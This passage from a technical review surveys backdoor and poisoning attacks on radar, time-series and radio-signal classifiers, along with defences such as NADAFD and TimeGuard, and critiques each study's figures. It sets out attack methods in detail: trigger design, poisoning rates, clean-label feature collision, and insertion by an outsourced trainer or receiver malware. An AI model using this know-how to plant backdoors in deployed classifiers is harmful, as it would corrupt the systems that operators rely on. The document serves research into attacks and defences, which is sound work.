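Li, Weng and colleagues make a narrower, more plausible claim in *Backdoor attack design and evaluation system and method*, a patent whose inventors include the same four researchers. They claim the first automatic multi-objective search for a SAR trigger. The 2024 defence does not contradict this, because it used a genetic algorithm to choose ways of altering training images, not to find triggers.

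### Poisoning a shared model

Radar images are expensive to collect, so developers have a reason to use other people's data or models. Gao and colleagues warn that someone who starts from an unchecked pre-trained model may inherit a backdoor. Developers can also pool resources through federated learning, in which several organisations, called clients, train copies of a model on their own images and send the changes to a central server. The server averages the changes, usually giving more weight to clients with more data, and sends the new shared model back for another round. The images never leave the clients, which protects their privacy but prevents the server from checking the images.

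Hou and colleagues studied a backdoor attack in this setting and proposed a defence called NADAFD. In their experiments, ten clients trained a shared network for 200 rounds, and the server used half of the clients in each round. One to five clients were malicious. A malicious client controlled its own images, labels and training but could not see other clients' data. It added a trigger to 10% to 50% of its images and gave those images the target label.

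These percentages are shares of one client's data. If clients hold equal amounts of data and three out of ten each poison 30% of theirs, the attackers have altered 9% of all the training data, or about 250 of the 2,814 images in the MSTAR training set.

The trigger is described as a 3 × 3 block of bright pixels embedded in the image's low spatial frequencies, which represent gradual changes in brightness and contain most of a SAR image's energy. But a compact block has sharp edges, so its energy is spread over a wide range of frequencies, and keeping only the low ones would blur it into a broader, fainter patch. It is unclear whether the networks received the sharp block or the blurred one, and so how visible the trigger was.

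With ordinary averaging, the attack's success rate on MSTAR was between 96.5% and 99.4% when the malicious clients attacked in every round, depending on how unevenly the vehicle types were spread among the clients. When they attacked in only one round, it was still between 92.2% and 98.2%. The attack reduced clean accuracy from 95.0% with no malicious clients to 89.4% with three attacking in every round.

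### How NADAFD limits malicious clients

NADAFD first looks for differences between the clients' updates, which are their changes to the model's weights. The server applies a wavelet transform to each update and calculates the energy at each position in the result. At each position, it subtracts the lowest energy among the clients from the highest, and it marks the positions where the difference is unusually large. The marks show where the updates differ but not which client is malicious, and an honest client with unusual data could also cause a large difference.

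The server next creates training images intended to make the network ignore the trigger:

x_adv = x(1 + N) + ξ · T · M

The image x is multiplied, pixel by pixel, by 1 + N, where N is Gamma-distributed noise that imitates speckle. T is a trigger pattern, ξ sets its strength, and M confines it to the marked positions. These images keep their correct labels, so a network trained on them learns that T does not indicate the target label.

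Hou and colleagues use the same symbol T for the attacker's trigger and do not explain how the server would obtain it. If they gave the server the real trigger, the test was easier than a real defender's task. The marked positions also come from the model's weights, not its images, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that M does not necessarily show where the trigger is.

Finally, the server scores each client by how much its update and its model's outputs have changed since the previous round. A client with score H gets a weight in the average proportional to e^(−H), so a score of 0.5 gives a factor of 0.61 and a score of 2 gives 0.14. Clients with the highest scores get no weight. Because this penalises erratic behaviour, a malicious client that behaves consistently might avoid a high score.

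The table shows attack success rates when the distribution of vehicle or ship types among the clients was moderately uneven. OpenSARShip is a set of radar images of six types of ship. Krum and Lockdown are earlier defences that were not designed for SAR. Krum is meant to exclude updates that differ from the rest, and Lockdown restricts each client's training to part of the network.

| Server's method | MSTAR, one poisoned round | MSTAR, every round | OpenSARShip, one poisoned round | OpenSARShip, every round |
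|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary averaging | 95.6% | 98.3% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| Krum | 52.2% | 70.7% | 54.6% | 74.0% |
| Lockdown | 16.2% | 26.5% | 18.0% | 29.1% |
| NADAFD | 5.7% | 9.3% | 7.4% | 11.2% |

NADAFD also preserved accuracy. In the MSTAR experiments, with three malicious clients attacking in every round, its accuracy on clean images was 92.2%, nearly 3 percentage points higher than with ordinary averaging. When no client was malicious, the two methods were about equally accurate.

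The paper gives inconsistent figures for the remaining risk. Its discussion of settings puts attack success below 3% on both datasets when 30% of clients attack in every round and each poisons 30% of its data. The tables give about 9% for MSTAR and 11% for OpenSARShip in what appears to be the same situation. The higher figures are safer to use and still represent a large reduction.

An experiment that removed one component of the defense at a time helps address the doubt about T. For MSTAR attacks in every round, removing the artificial training images raised attack success from 9.3% to 16.4%. So even if the server did have the real trigger, that would explain only a small part of the fall from 98.3%. Removing the comparison of updates raised success to 25.3%, and removing the client scores raised it to 14.9%.

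These experiments do not establish that speckle hides triggers. Hou and colleagues varied the amount of speckle, from eight looks down to one, but measured accuracy on images without the trigger. Repeating the attack at each speckle level and comparing success rates would test the idea directly. Hou and colleagues also did not report how often an unpoisoned network assigns triggered images to the target label, so some of the remaining 9% may be ordinary misclassification caused by a bright spot. They did not test an attacker who knows how NADAFD works and adapts to it.

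### A planted shortcut in MSTAR

Scharf, Trenti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification*, altered the MSTAR dataset to test whether they could detect when a classifier relies on the wrong part of an image. They used a tensor network, which represents a large array of weights as a product of smaller arrays. Physicists developed this method to describe quantum systems, and it provides a measure of how much each input contributes to the model.

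To calculate this measure for a pixel, they mathematically divide the trained model into that pixel and everything else. In this model, the division gives at most two positive numbers that add up to 1, here called p and q. The pixel's entropy is

H = −p ln p − q ln q

If p is 1 and q is 0, the entropy is 0 and the pixel has no connection with the rest of the model. If they are 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33, and if they are equal, it reaches its maximum of 0.69. The calculation needs only the trained model, not any images.

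Scharf and colleagues used eight MSTAR vehicle types and shrank the images to 32 × 32 pixels. They randomly assigned 6,626 images to training and 2,840 to testing. The network trained on unaltered images had a test accuracy of 99.05%, and the pixels with the highest entropy were in the centre, where the vehicles are. (A random split makes the test easier, since two images of a vehicle from nearly the same angle can end up on opposite sides.)

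They then replaced one background pixel in every image with a value that encoded the vehicle type, from 0.8 for the first type to 0.1 for the last, with slight random variation. The new network scored 99.3% on test images altered the same way but 92.68% on the originals. The altered pixel had by far the highest entropy.

In a further experiment, they multiplied the whole background by a noise pattern specific to the vehicle type and left the central area unchanged. The alteration was barely visible. Accuracy was 99.86% on altered test images and 82.18% on the originals. The network made about 506 errors on the 2,840 original images, compared with 27 for the network trained on unaltered data. They call the noise speckle, but it resembles speckle only in being multiplicative. Real speckle differs in every image, but this pattern was the same in all images of one vehicle type, so the network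 could learn it as a label.

This is data poisoning, but not a targeted backdoor. Every training image kept its correct label, and every vehicle type had its own pattern, so no single type was the target. The pattern also matched the true vehicle type in the altered test images, so the 99.86% is the share of correct answers, not an attack success rate. Measuring a backdoor would require putting one type's pattern on images of other vehicles and counting how often the network gave the pattern's type, a test the researchers do not report.

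Accuracy dropped to 82.18% when the pattern was missing. The network had still learned a good deal about the vehicles, or its accuracy would have been much lower. A conflicting pattern could cause more errors than a missing one, but the experiment did not measure how many. The single-pixel result is harder to interpret because the original pixel also has a value. If that value happens to be near 0.1, the network may use it as evidence for the last vehicle type, so an unaltered image can contain a misleading code.

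The paper's results do not support its description of tensor networks as robust to data poisoning. The network learned both shortcuts and lost 6 and 17 percentage points of accuracy on the original images. The paper also did not compare it with a conventional neural network. The entropy maps revealed the problem, but this was easy because the vehicle is always in the centre of the image and the planted feature was outside the vehicle. A planted feature on the vehicle would be harder to distinguish from a legitimate one.

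### Shortcuts already in the backgrounds

Some methods classify MSTAR images well even when the vehicles are hidden, so the dataset's backgrounds must already contain shortcuts. For example, if each vehicle type stood on its own patch of ground while an aircraft collected the images, small differences in vegetation or soil would indicate the type.

Networks differ in how much they rely on the background. The unaltered tensor network of Scharf and colleagues made little use of it. Gao and colleagues describe another study in which the background contributed substantially to SAR classification. After adversarial training, which adds deliberately misleading examples with correct labels, that study's network relied mainly on the vehicle.

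Background shortcuts complicate backdoor experiments. A trigger placed in the background may resemble the ground under the target vehicle, so that even an unpoisoned network assigns the target label. A trigger may also be easy to learn only because the rest of the background is uniform, and it might fail among trees, roads and buildings.

A defence that looks for reliance on the background could flag a network that nobody has poisoned. Testing it on MSTAR alone would not show whether it can distinguish an attacker's shortcut from one that the data collection created. Researchers could get a clearer answer by placing the same vehicle images on new backgrounds and repeating the tests with both poisoned and unpoisoned networks.

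### Range profiles

Gao and colleagues describe an evasion attack in which researchers slightly changed the echo strength at every distance in the profile of an An-26 transport aircraft, and the network classified it as a Yak-42 airliner. In another attack, they changed the echo strength only at selected distances, and the network classified an An-26 as a small Cessna. The second attack is closer to physically possible, because a jammer could in principle add false echoes at those distances.

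These results show that small changes can mislead a range-profile classifier, but not that a network would learn a trigger from poisoned data. Gao and colleagues note that range profiles are sensitive to the target's angle, to signal strength and to shifts along the line of sight. If each cell of the profile covers 30 cm, an error of 3 m in the estimated distance moves the aircraft's peaks by ten cells. A trigger at a fixed position in the stored array would then fall on a different part of the aircraft, unless the processing aligned the profiles first. This problem resembles the effect of an unknown carrier phase on a rotation trigger. An experiment that edits already aligned profiles would avoid the misalignment.

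A radar also combines echoes over time, so a physical trigger would have to survive that processing to appear in a profile or image. The attacks by Hou and colleagues and the patterns planted by Scharf and colleagues both bypass this step.

The 2023 review found no existing backdoor research on radar images or range profiles, but it did not cover micro-Doppler signatures or the recognition of radars from their transmitted pulses. Recognising a radar from its pulses is similar to RF fingerprinting, which also identifies a transmitter from its signal. The fingerprinting attacks by Zhao and colleagues are therefore a closer comparison for this task than the experiments on SAR images, although Wi-Fi and LoRa signals differ considerably from radar pulses.

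## Experiments on other sensor time series

A range profile is a single row of numbers. Many other sensors also produce a row of numbers, with one value for each moment, called a time series. Examples include electrocardiograms, seismometer recordings and the intensity curves of infrared sources. Backdoor attacks on time series target either classification models, which return a label, or forecasting models, which predict the next values.

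### Less room for a trigger

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series*, argue that an effective trigger is harder to hide in a time series than in an image, because a series has fewer values and less freedom to vary. A heartbeat in ECG5000, a dataset of electrocardiograms, has 140 values. Altering nine pixels changes 0.05% of a 128 × 128 radar image, while altering nine values changes 6.4% of the heartbeat. Neighbouring values in a heartbeat are also closely related, so a sudden jump stands out when someone plots the curve. (A window of I/Q samples is similarly short, but its values already jump about.)

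Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), by contrast, argue in *BACKTIME* that people are worse at noticing alterations in a time series than in a photograph, because reading a time series often takes specialist knowledge. The two claims are compatible. Anyone can see a spike in a smooth heartbeat, but a small, smooth change may escape a person who does not know what a normal heartbeat looks like.

### Fixed waveforms and TimeTrojan

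The simplest attack adds the same kind of waveform to every poisoned series and changes its label. Jiang and colleagues tried three versions on 13 datasets with three types of neural network, poisoning 10% of the training examples. Two versions set 5% of the values alternately to the maximum and minimum of the series, one at the start and the other over its peaks and troughs. The third added a hum like the interference that power lines leave in electrocardiograms, with a size of 10% of the signal's range.

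The abrupt patterns had attack success rates between 42.5% and 62.4%, and the hum between 64.3% and 80.6%. All three usually lowered clean accuracy by several points. On ArabicDigits, a dataset with ten classes, the pattern at the start succeeded 52% to 57% of the time, compared with about 10% expected from guessing. The networks had therefore learned the trigger, though not reliably, and Jiang and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that fixed patterns hardly work on time series. Eight of the 13 datasets have only two classes, and a success rate near 50% on those is harder to interpret without the rate for an unpoisoned network, which the paper does not report.

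*Towards Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning based Time Series Classification* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced TimeTrojan, an attack that chooses the trigger's position more carefully. According to *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), TimeTrojan calculates how much a small change at each time step affects the network's score for the target class, and puts the trigger at the most sensitive steps. It then adjusts the trigger's values with differential evolution, a search that creates new candidates by adding a fraction of the difference between two existing candidates to a third. Unlike a fixed waveform, which requires no knowledge of the network, TimeTrojan requires either the victim's network or a substitute on which to calculate the sensitivities.

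### A different trigger for each series

Jiang and colleagues' own attack trains a second network, the generator, to produce a trigger for each series. Training alternates between the two networks. The generator learns changes that make the classifier return the target label, and the classifier then learns from the altered series. No value may change by more than 10% of the signal's range, and the average trigger size was 2.1% of the range.

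The experiments covered two kinds of attacker. The first trains the classifier and gives it to the victim. The second uses an already trained generator to poison 10% of the training data, and the victim then trains the classifier. The table shows results for one of the three networks, a convolutional network called a TCN. Each pair of numbers gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate.

| Dataset (classes) | No poisoning | Pattern at start | Hum | Generated, attacker trains | Generated, victim trains |
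|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG5000 (5) | 94.6%, – | 88.2%, 56.1% | 89.6%, 76.2% | 92.7%, 100% | 89.5%, 89.0% |
| Earthquakes (2) | 72.5%, – | 66.9%, 51.7% | 66.6%, 72.1% | 71.4%, 100% | 66.9%, 81.1% |
| UWave (8) | 93.4%, – | 87.0%, 43.7% | 87.5%, 66.7% | 90.4%, 98.0% | 87.3%, 72.5% |
| ArabicDigits (10) | 99.4%, – | 92.8%, 52.4% | 93.5%, 68.7% | 97.1%, 96.1% | 94.2%, 77.4% |

Across all datasets and networks, the attack's success rate averaged 81.6% when the victim trained the classifier. Clean accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points, twice as much as when the attacker did the training. Using a generator trained on ten other datasets reduced the success rate by at most 4 points, so an attacker may not need a new generator for each kind of data.

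It is again unclear how much of this success comes from poisoning without a success rate for an unpoisoned network, because the generator searches for the same kind of small changes as an evasion attack. As with AT-GAN's triggers for radio signals, the attacker must also know the whole series in advance, so the attack suits stored files better than live measurements unless the attacker can predict the signal.

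### Triggers chosen by frequency

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on Time Series Classification in the Frequency Domain*, also think that triggers borrowed from computer vision do not suit time series. Their attack, FreqBack, measures how sensitive a network is to each frequency and builds the trigger from the frequencies that affect the network most.

The choice of frequency matters because a network may filter out some triggers before it can learn them. Suppose a network begins by averaging neighbouring pairs of values. A fast trigger of 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 becomes 0, 0 and disappears, while a slower trigger of 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 becomes 0.5, −0.5 and keeps its full strength. This network can learn only the slower trigger, even though both change every value by the same amount. Another network might respond mainly to fast changes, so an attacker again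 needs access to the victim's network or a good substitute.

### TrojanTime needs no training data

*TrojanTime* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who can alter the finished model but has never seen its training data. The attacker starts with an unrelated set of time series and resizes them to the length the model accepts. The model would probably put most of them in only a few classes, so the attacker changes each series in small steps until the model assigns it to a chosen class, and repeats this for every class. These altered series replace the missing training data.

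The attacker then makes copies with the trigger and continues training the model to minimise

L = L_keep + λ · L_trigger

L_keep is the mean squared difference between the model's old and new outputs on the altered series, so it discourages changes in normal behaviour. L_trigger is the cross-entropy between the model's outputs on the triggered copies and the target label. λ sets the balance between the two losses and is 1 in the experiments. The attacker also freezes the layers that store averages and variances from the original training data, because the substitute data would distort these statistics. The attacker poisons none of the victim's data.

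Dong and colleagues tested five triggers, based on Jiang and colleagues' fixed waveforms, on eight datasets and four networks. Without an attack, clean accuracy averaged 81.8%. Two of the triggers overwrite values in the series with an abrupt pattern. With the pattern in a fixed position, clean accuracy averaged 73.9% and attack success 86.3%. With the pattern in random positions, clean accuracy averaged 67.0% and attack success 90.3%. The other three triggers, which add a weak hum to the series, succeeded about 67% of the time. The abrupt patterns therefore did better than the hums, the reverse of Jiang and colleagues' result. Dong and colleagues explain that overwriting values changes a series' frequencies more than adding a weak hum does.

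But many of the successful attacks did not produce a useful backdoor, because the network also lost much of its accuracy on clean inputs. On the four-class dataset TwoPatterns, the clean accuracy of one network, MACNN, fell from 100% to 25.9% after the attack, while the attack success rate was 100% with all five triggers. A network that gives every input the target label would produce similar figures. MACNN shows the same pattern on two other datasets.

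On Earthquakes, 13 of the 20 combinations of network and trigger had a clean accuracy of 74.8% and an attack success of 100%. A network that always answered with the target class would get the same scores if 104 of the 139 test recordings belong to that class. The problem is harder to see here because unattacked networks scored similarly, between 71.2% and 77.0%. The averages therefore exaggerate how well the attack works. It does work in some cases, such as on ECG5000, where the fixed-position pattern succeeded every time against the InceptionTime network and clean accuracy fell only from 94.2% to 93.9%.

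### Making a model forecast a chosen future

A forecasting dataset is usually one long recording of several quantities, called variables or channels. Software cuts the recording into overlapping windows, and the model must predict the later part of each window from the earlier part. The later measurements serve as the labels, so an attacker changes the labels by editing the recording.

In an invented example, a model receives five hourly traffic counts and predicts the next three. Part of the recording reads

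50, 51, 52, 51, 52, 53, 52, 53

The attacker wants the model to predict a steep fall after a certain trigger. The trigger replaces two values with the preceding count plus 2 and minus 1, and the target pattern replaces the following three with that count minus 5, 10 and 15. The preceding count is 52, so the recording becomes

50, 51, 52, 54, 51, 47, 42, 37

In this forecasting example, the attacker changes the future values that the model is trained to predict. A classifier would receive only the first five values, and the attacker would change one label, perhaps from "normal" to "congested". After training on enough altered sequences, the forecasting model may predict 55, 50, 45 from 60, 61, 60, 62, 59, although the traffic is steady.

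Success is also a matter of degree. If the attacker's pattern is 55, 50, 45 and the model predicts 56, 51, 44, its mean absolute error from that pattern is (1 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 1. A model that ignored the trigger and predicted 60 each time would have an error of (5 + 10 + 15) / 3 = 10. A lower error means a stronger attack only when compared with an unpoisoned model's error.

Windows overlap, so the next window in the example still contains the whole trigger, but one value of the target pattern has moved into its past, leaving two in the future. In BackTime, the first such attack on forecasts of several variables, Lin and colleagues treat a window as triggered only if it contains the full trigger, and give it less weight as less of the pattern remains in its future. A graph neural network, which models how the variables affect one another, generates the triggers. The attacker poisons moments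 at which a clean model forecasts badly, because an experiment on road traffic data showed that these are the easiest to attack. Once the poisoned model is in use, the attacker must calculate the trigger from past values only, because later values have not been measured yet.

### BadTime and longer forecasts

BackTime's experiments cover forecasts of up to 12 steps. BadTime, by Xiang and colleagues, extends this to between 96 and 720 steps but assumes that the attacker also controls training. BadTime can put parts of the trigger in other variables, timed to match the delay before those variables affect the forecast target. For instance, if temperature affects electricity demand several hours later, changing the temperature readings can alter the demand forecast. During training, BadTime gives the few poisoned values extra weight so that the clean data do not swamp them.

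In the main experiments, the attacker poisoned 10% of the training windows, and the trigger changed 28 values in each. The table shows the error relative to the attacker's target on ETTh1, a dataset of electricity transformer measurements.

| Forecast length | Unpoisoned | BackTime | BadTime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 steps | 0.781 | 0.750 | 0.336 |
| 192 steps | 0.848 | 0.768 | 0.465 |
| 336 steps | 0.904 | 0.781 | 0.467 |
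| 720 steps | 0.960 | 0.857 | 0.505 |

At these lengths, BackTime barely reduces the error compared with no attack, while BadTime roughly halves it. The comparison favours BadTime, because BackTime's attacker only edits data. BadTime's target pattern also fills only the first 55% of the forecast, or 396 of the 720 steps it is claimed to control, and the attacker leaves the rest alone. The error is measured over all 720 steps, so even a perfect attack would not reduce it to zero.

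Clean forecasts hardly suffered. Over seven datasets and six networks, their average error rose by 0.7%.

### TimeGuard

Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TIMEGUARD*, adapted 13 existing defences to forecasting and found that most did little. They give two reasons. First, an attacker often poisons only some channels, so a defence that evaluates whole windows is working with mostly clean data. Second, networks learn poisoned windows about as quickly as clean ones, so a low training loss does not identify the poisoned ones.

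Their own defence, TimeGuard, decides separately for each channel of each window whether to train on it. It begins with a small trusted pool chosen by two tests:

- A network learns to reconstruct the past from the future. The attacker planted a link from trigger to target pattern but not the reverse, so poisoned windows should be harder to reconstruct.
- Poisoned windows contain similar triggers followed by similar patterns, and so resemble one another. TimeGuard prefers windows that differ from their nearest neighbours.

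The similarity test uses a correlation weighted toward the boundary between past and future, where the trigger meets the pattern. A value k steps from the boundary has weight e^(−k²/8), which is 0.61 at two steps and 0.01 at six. Each test keeps 20% of the windows, and the pool starts with those that pass both. It then grows to half of the data by adding windows that are both unusual and easy to forecast.

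Nguyen and colleagues tested 12-step forecasts, with triggers at 3% of time points in 30% of the channels. The table gives average results for three networks attacked with BackTime. A good defence keeps the clean error low and the error relative to the attacker's target high. PDB is the strongest earlier defence but, unlike TimeGuard, needs some data known to be clean.

| Dataset | Error | No defence | PDB | TimeGuard |
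|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | Clean | 17.6 | 19.0 | 18.0 |
| PEMS03 | From attacker's target | 14.2 | 22.4 | 39.3 |
| Weather | Clean | 10.8 | 11.7 | 10.7 |
| Weather | From attacker's target | 15.9 | 56.4 | 66.5 |
| ETTm1 | Clean | 1.11 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| ETTm1 | From attacker's target | 0.81 | 1.42 | 1.44 |

TimeGuard also worked on PEMS03 against a version of FreqBack adapted to forecasting, raising the error relative to the attacker's target from 14.7 to 57.8. On ETTm1, clean error rose by 14% under BackTime, although the abstract claims that it stays within 5%. A forecast can be far from both the attacker's target and the truth, so a large error relative to the target does not show that the forecast is right.

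With the full TimeGuard defence, the error from BackTime's target on PEMS03 was 39.3. Judging whole windows instead of single channels reduced it to 14.9, almost as low as with no defence, while leaving out both initial tests reduced it only to 38.6. TimeGuard's protection against BackTime therefore comes mostly from separating the channels and from the way the pool grows.

### Which data came from sensors

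The classification datasets come from benchmark collections that mix measurements with other kinds of data. The forecasting datasets are mostly measurements.

| Datasets | What the values record | Physical sensor? |
|---|---|---|
| ECG5000, ECG200, ECG | Heart voltage | Yes |
| Earthquakes | Ground motion | Yes |
| UWave, KickvsPunch, Haptics | Human movement | Yes |
| ElectricDevices, PowerCons, Electricity | Electricity use | Yes |
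| PEMS03, Weather, ETT series | Road traffic, weather, transformers | Yes |
| ArabicDigits | Features calculated from speech | Yes, after processing |
| Wine, Coffee | Light spectra | Yes, but not over time |
| BirdChicken | Outlines taken from images | Only through a camera |
| ShapeletSim, TwoPatterns | Simulated signals | No |
| NetFlow | Computer network traffic | No |
| Exchange | Currency rates | No |

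The attacks also work on real data. When the victim trained the model, Jiang and colleagues' generated triggers succeeded 84% to 89% of the time on ECG5000 and 82% to 85% on NetFlow. The lowest rates, 69% to 77%, were on UWave, a set of accelerometer recordings of gestures. UWave also has eight classes, so the type of sensor may not explain the lower rates.

Some of the datasets are too small to support precise figures. BirdChicken has 40 examples and KickvsPunch has 26, so poisoning 10% of the training data means altering two to four series. Even where the clean data came from a sensor, the trigger was added after recording. Xiang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could tamper with smart meters or falsify readings in transit, but in their experiments they wrote the trigger directly into the stored values.

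## Attacks that leave the training labels correct

Most of the attacks described so far give poisoned examples a false label, which an inspector might notice. A clean-label attack usually avoids this by adding the trigger only to examples that already belong to the target class. It suits an attacker who has no control over the labelling. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) studies such a case, in which human annotators correctly label the attacker's altered examples.

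### Why a network can ignore the trigger

Suppose the target label is BPSK, a modulation with two phases. In a label-changing attack, a poisoned example might be an 8PSK signal labelled BPSK. Only the trigger supports that label, so the network has to use the trigger to fit the example. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned example really is BPSK, and the triggered term of the training objective becomes

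ρ · E[ℓ(f(T(x); θ), t) | y = t]

where the condition y = t restricts the average to inputs whose correct label is the target. The network can make this term small by recognising BPSK and ignoring the trigger.

Poisoned examples can teach a network much less about the trigger when their labels are correct. A network computes a raw score for each class, then converts the scores to probabilities. With cross-entropy loss, raising the labelled class's raw score reduces the loss at a rate of 1 − p, where p is the probability the network already gives that class. If the network recognises genuine BPSK with p = 0.99, the rate is 0.01. For an 8PSK signal falsely labelled BPSK, p might be 0.01 and the rate 0.99, so the mislabelled example pushes the network towards the trigger 99 times as hard.

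In *COMBAT*, Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested the kind of fixed patch that Gu and colleagues had used, but without changing the labels. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They poisoned half of the target class, or 5% of the training set, and the attack success rate was 5.49%. Such patches succeed almost every time when the labels are changed.

### Making the trigger matter

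*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) lists three ways to make backdoor attacks work when the training labels are correct, which are using a stronger trigger, suppressing the features that identify the class, and feature collision.

A pattern of stripes across the whole image might be a stronger trigger, and it succeeded 69% of the time in Huynh and colleagues' comparison. *Narcissus* (2022) instead computes a trigger from examples of the target class, without access to the rest of the training data. The attacker poisons 0.5% of the target class, which is 0.05% of the training set.

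To suppress the real features, the attacker alters target-class images to resemble other classes, then adds the trigger. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) attributes this method to Turner and colleagues and explains that the alteration makes the images harder to learn. If the alteration lowers p from 0.99 to 0.5, the rate in the example above rises from 0.01 to 0.5. Huynh and colleagues measured a 66% success rate for this attack.

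In a feature-collision attack, the attacker slightly changes a target-class example until its features resemble those of a triggered example from another class. Features here are the numbers that a network computes in its later layers, just before its output. A network that learns to give the poisoned example the target label will then tend to give the triggered example that label too. The poisoned example does not need to contain the trigger.

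Huynh and colleagues trained a network to generate triggers, but its changes tended to fool even an unpoisoned classifier, so the result was partly an evasion attack. They then penalised the generator when an unpoisoned classifier misclassified triggered images, and the attack still succeeded 97.7% of the time on CIFAR-10. The two radio experiments below do not control for evasion in this way.

### The hidden backdoor on modulation classifiers

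*Hidden Backdoor Attack against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Modulation Classifiers* (Huang, Liu and Wang, 2023) applied feature collision to RadioML to make the classifier label 8PSK signals as BPSK when the trigger was present. The trigger was a random pattern, usually 40 samples long, at a random position in the 128-sample window.

To make a poisoned example, they added the trigger to an 8PSK signal, took a genuine BPSK signal, and searched for a small change p that minimised

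‖F(x₈ + trigger) − F(x_B + p)‖²

Here x₈ is the 8PSK signal, x_B is the BPSK signal, F gives the network's features, and p is a perturbation whose values could not exceed 0.0001. The attacker puts x_B + p in the training set with its correct label, BPSK. When the classifier is in use, the attacker transmits the trigger while someone else's 8PSK signal is arriving, and the receiver picks up the sum of the two.

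The labels in this attack are correct because each poisoned signal is BPSK with a tiny alteration. Huang, Liu and Wang expect conventional statistical methods to identify these signals as BPSK. The attacker does not run the training and only needs to get poisoned examples into an open dataset that the victim uses.

The attacker also has to know the victim's network well enough to compute its features. Huang, Liu and Wang fine-tuned a pre-trained network to distinguish the two modulations. Fine-tuning probably preserves enough of the original features for the collision to survive. A victim who trains a network from scratch would get different features, and the experiment does not show whether the attack would still work.

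The poisoning rate was high. At each noise level, the training set had 100 poisoned BPSK signals, 150 clean ones and 250 clean 8PSK signals, so the attacker had altered 40% of the target class and 20% of the whole set. With a 40-sample trigger, the attack succeeded almost every time at all noise levels.

Guessing explains this result less easily than it might explain the rotation attack's success in heavy noise. Both labels have 250 examples, so a network that cannot tell the modulations apart would be no more accurate if it always predicted BPSK. But the success rate stayed near 100% even below −5 decibels, where the noise has more than three times the signal's power and the network often misclassified clean signals. The trigger may therefore be strong compared with the signal, and a strong trigger might make even an unpoisoned network classify signals as BPSK, especially when the only alternative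 is 8PSK. The study reports neither the trigger's strength nor the unpoisoned network's error rate.

It also assumes that the channel does not affect the trigger. In a real transmission, the trigger would arrive with its own unknown phase and strength. Placing the trigger at random positions in the training examples reduces the need for exact timing but does not address the unknown phase.

### Tang and colleagues' two attacks

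*RF Domain Backdoor Attack on Signal Classification via Stealthy Trigger*, by Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), compares a label-changing attack with one that keeps the labels correct. It extends a conference paper by Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2023), *Stealthy Backdoor Attack on RF Signal Classification*, which covers only the label-changing attack. The hidden backdoor came out a year before the 2024 paper, although Tang and colleagues believe theirs is the first clean-label attack on radio signals.

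In both versions of the attack, a developer sends training data and a network design to an outside company, where the attacker works. The attacker can alter the signals, set the loss function and train the network, and in the label-changing version can also alter the labels. After the developer installs the trained network, the attacker uses malware on the receiver to write the trigger into the received samples.

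The first task was to tell 24 modulations apart from windows of 1,024 I/Q samples, recorded at a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels. The second was to tell ORACLE's 16 radios apart from windows of 128 samples, recorded about 60 cm from the transmitter. The attacker poisoned at most 10% of the training windows and altered at most 10% of the samples in each poisoned window.

The trigger starts as Gaussian noise with the same average variance as the clean signals, calculated separately for I and Q. Tang and colleagues tried three placements: a continuous run at the start of the window, samples at fixed intervals, and samples at random positions. They expected a continuous run to be the easiest to detect, because it can contain several unusual values in a row.

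The attacker then optimises the trigger and the network together. In each round of training, the attacker first adjusts the trigger to reduce

Σ (α · A + β · M)

and then adjusts the network's weights to reduce this sum plus the ordinary loss on clean examples. M is the mean squared difference between a signal with and without the trigger, after rescaling, so it keeps the trigger small. The constants α and β set the balance between success and size. In the label-changing version, A is the loss relative to the target label:

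A = ℓ(f(T(x); θ), t)

The correct-label version replaces this with

A = 1 / ℓ(f(T(x); θ), y)

where y is the signal's correct label. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.105 and A is 9.5. If the probability falls to 0.1, the loss is 2.3 and A is 0.43. Reducing A therefore drives the network away from the correct answer whenever the trigger is present.

The correct-label version adds a second small change to the poisoned signals, intended to suppress their real features. The attacker adjusts this change to move the network's output towards equal probabilities for every class. No value in the change may exceed a thousandth of the signal's standard deviation. Even at a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels, the typical noise value is about 30 times that limit.

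The next table compares the two versions. The normalised mean squared error (NMSE) is the trigger's squared size, summed over the window and divided by the clean signal's squared variation. Unpoisoned networks had a clean accuracy of 92.50% for modulations and 98.19% for radios.

| Task and trigger position | Success, labels changed | Success, labels kept | Clean accuracy, labels changed | Clean accuracy, labels kept | NMSE, labels changed | NMSE, labels kept |
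|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modulation, start | 100% | 99.54% | 92.54% | 93.48% | 0.012 | 0.091 |
| Modulation, fixed intervals | 100% | 100% | 92.12% | 92.61% | 0.011 | 0.084 |
| Modulation, random | 100% | 100% | 92.54% | 93.40% | 0.011 | 0.087 |
| Radio, start | 99.28% | 99.80% | 97.66% | 98.08% | 0.0024 | 0.069 |
| Radio, fixed intervals | 99.55% | 99.96% | 98.56% | 98.32% | 0.0018 | 0.066 |
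| Radio, random | 99.61% | 100% | 98.32% | 97.74% | 0.011 or 0.0011 | 0.062 |

(The paper's table and chart disagree about one NMSE value, so both appear here.)

The abstract reports a success rate above 99.2%, a loss of clean accuracy below 0.6% and an NMSE below 0.091, but these limits combine results from the two versions of the attack. The lowest success rate and the largest loss of accuracy, 0.53 percentage points, come from the version that changes labels, while the largest NMSE comes from the version that leaves them correct.

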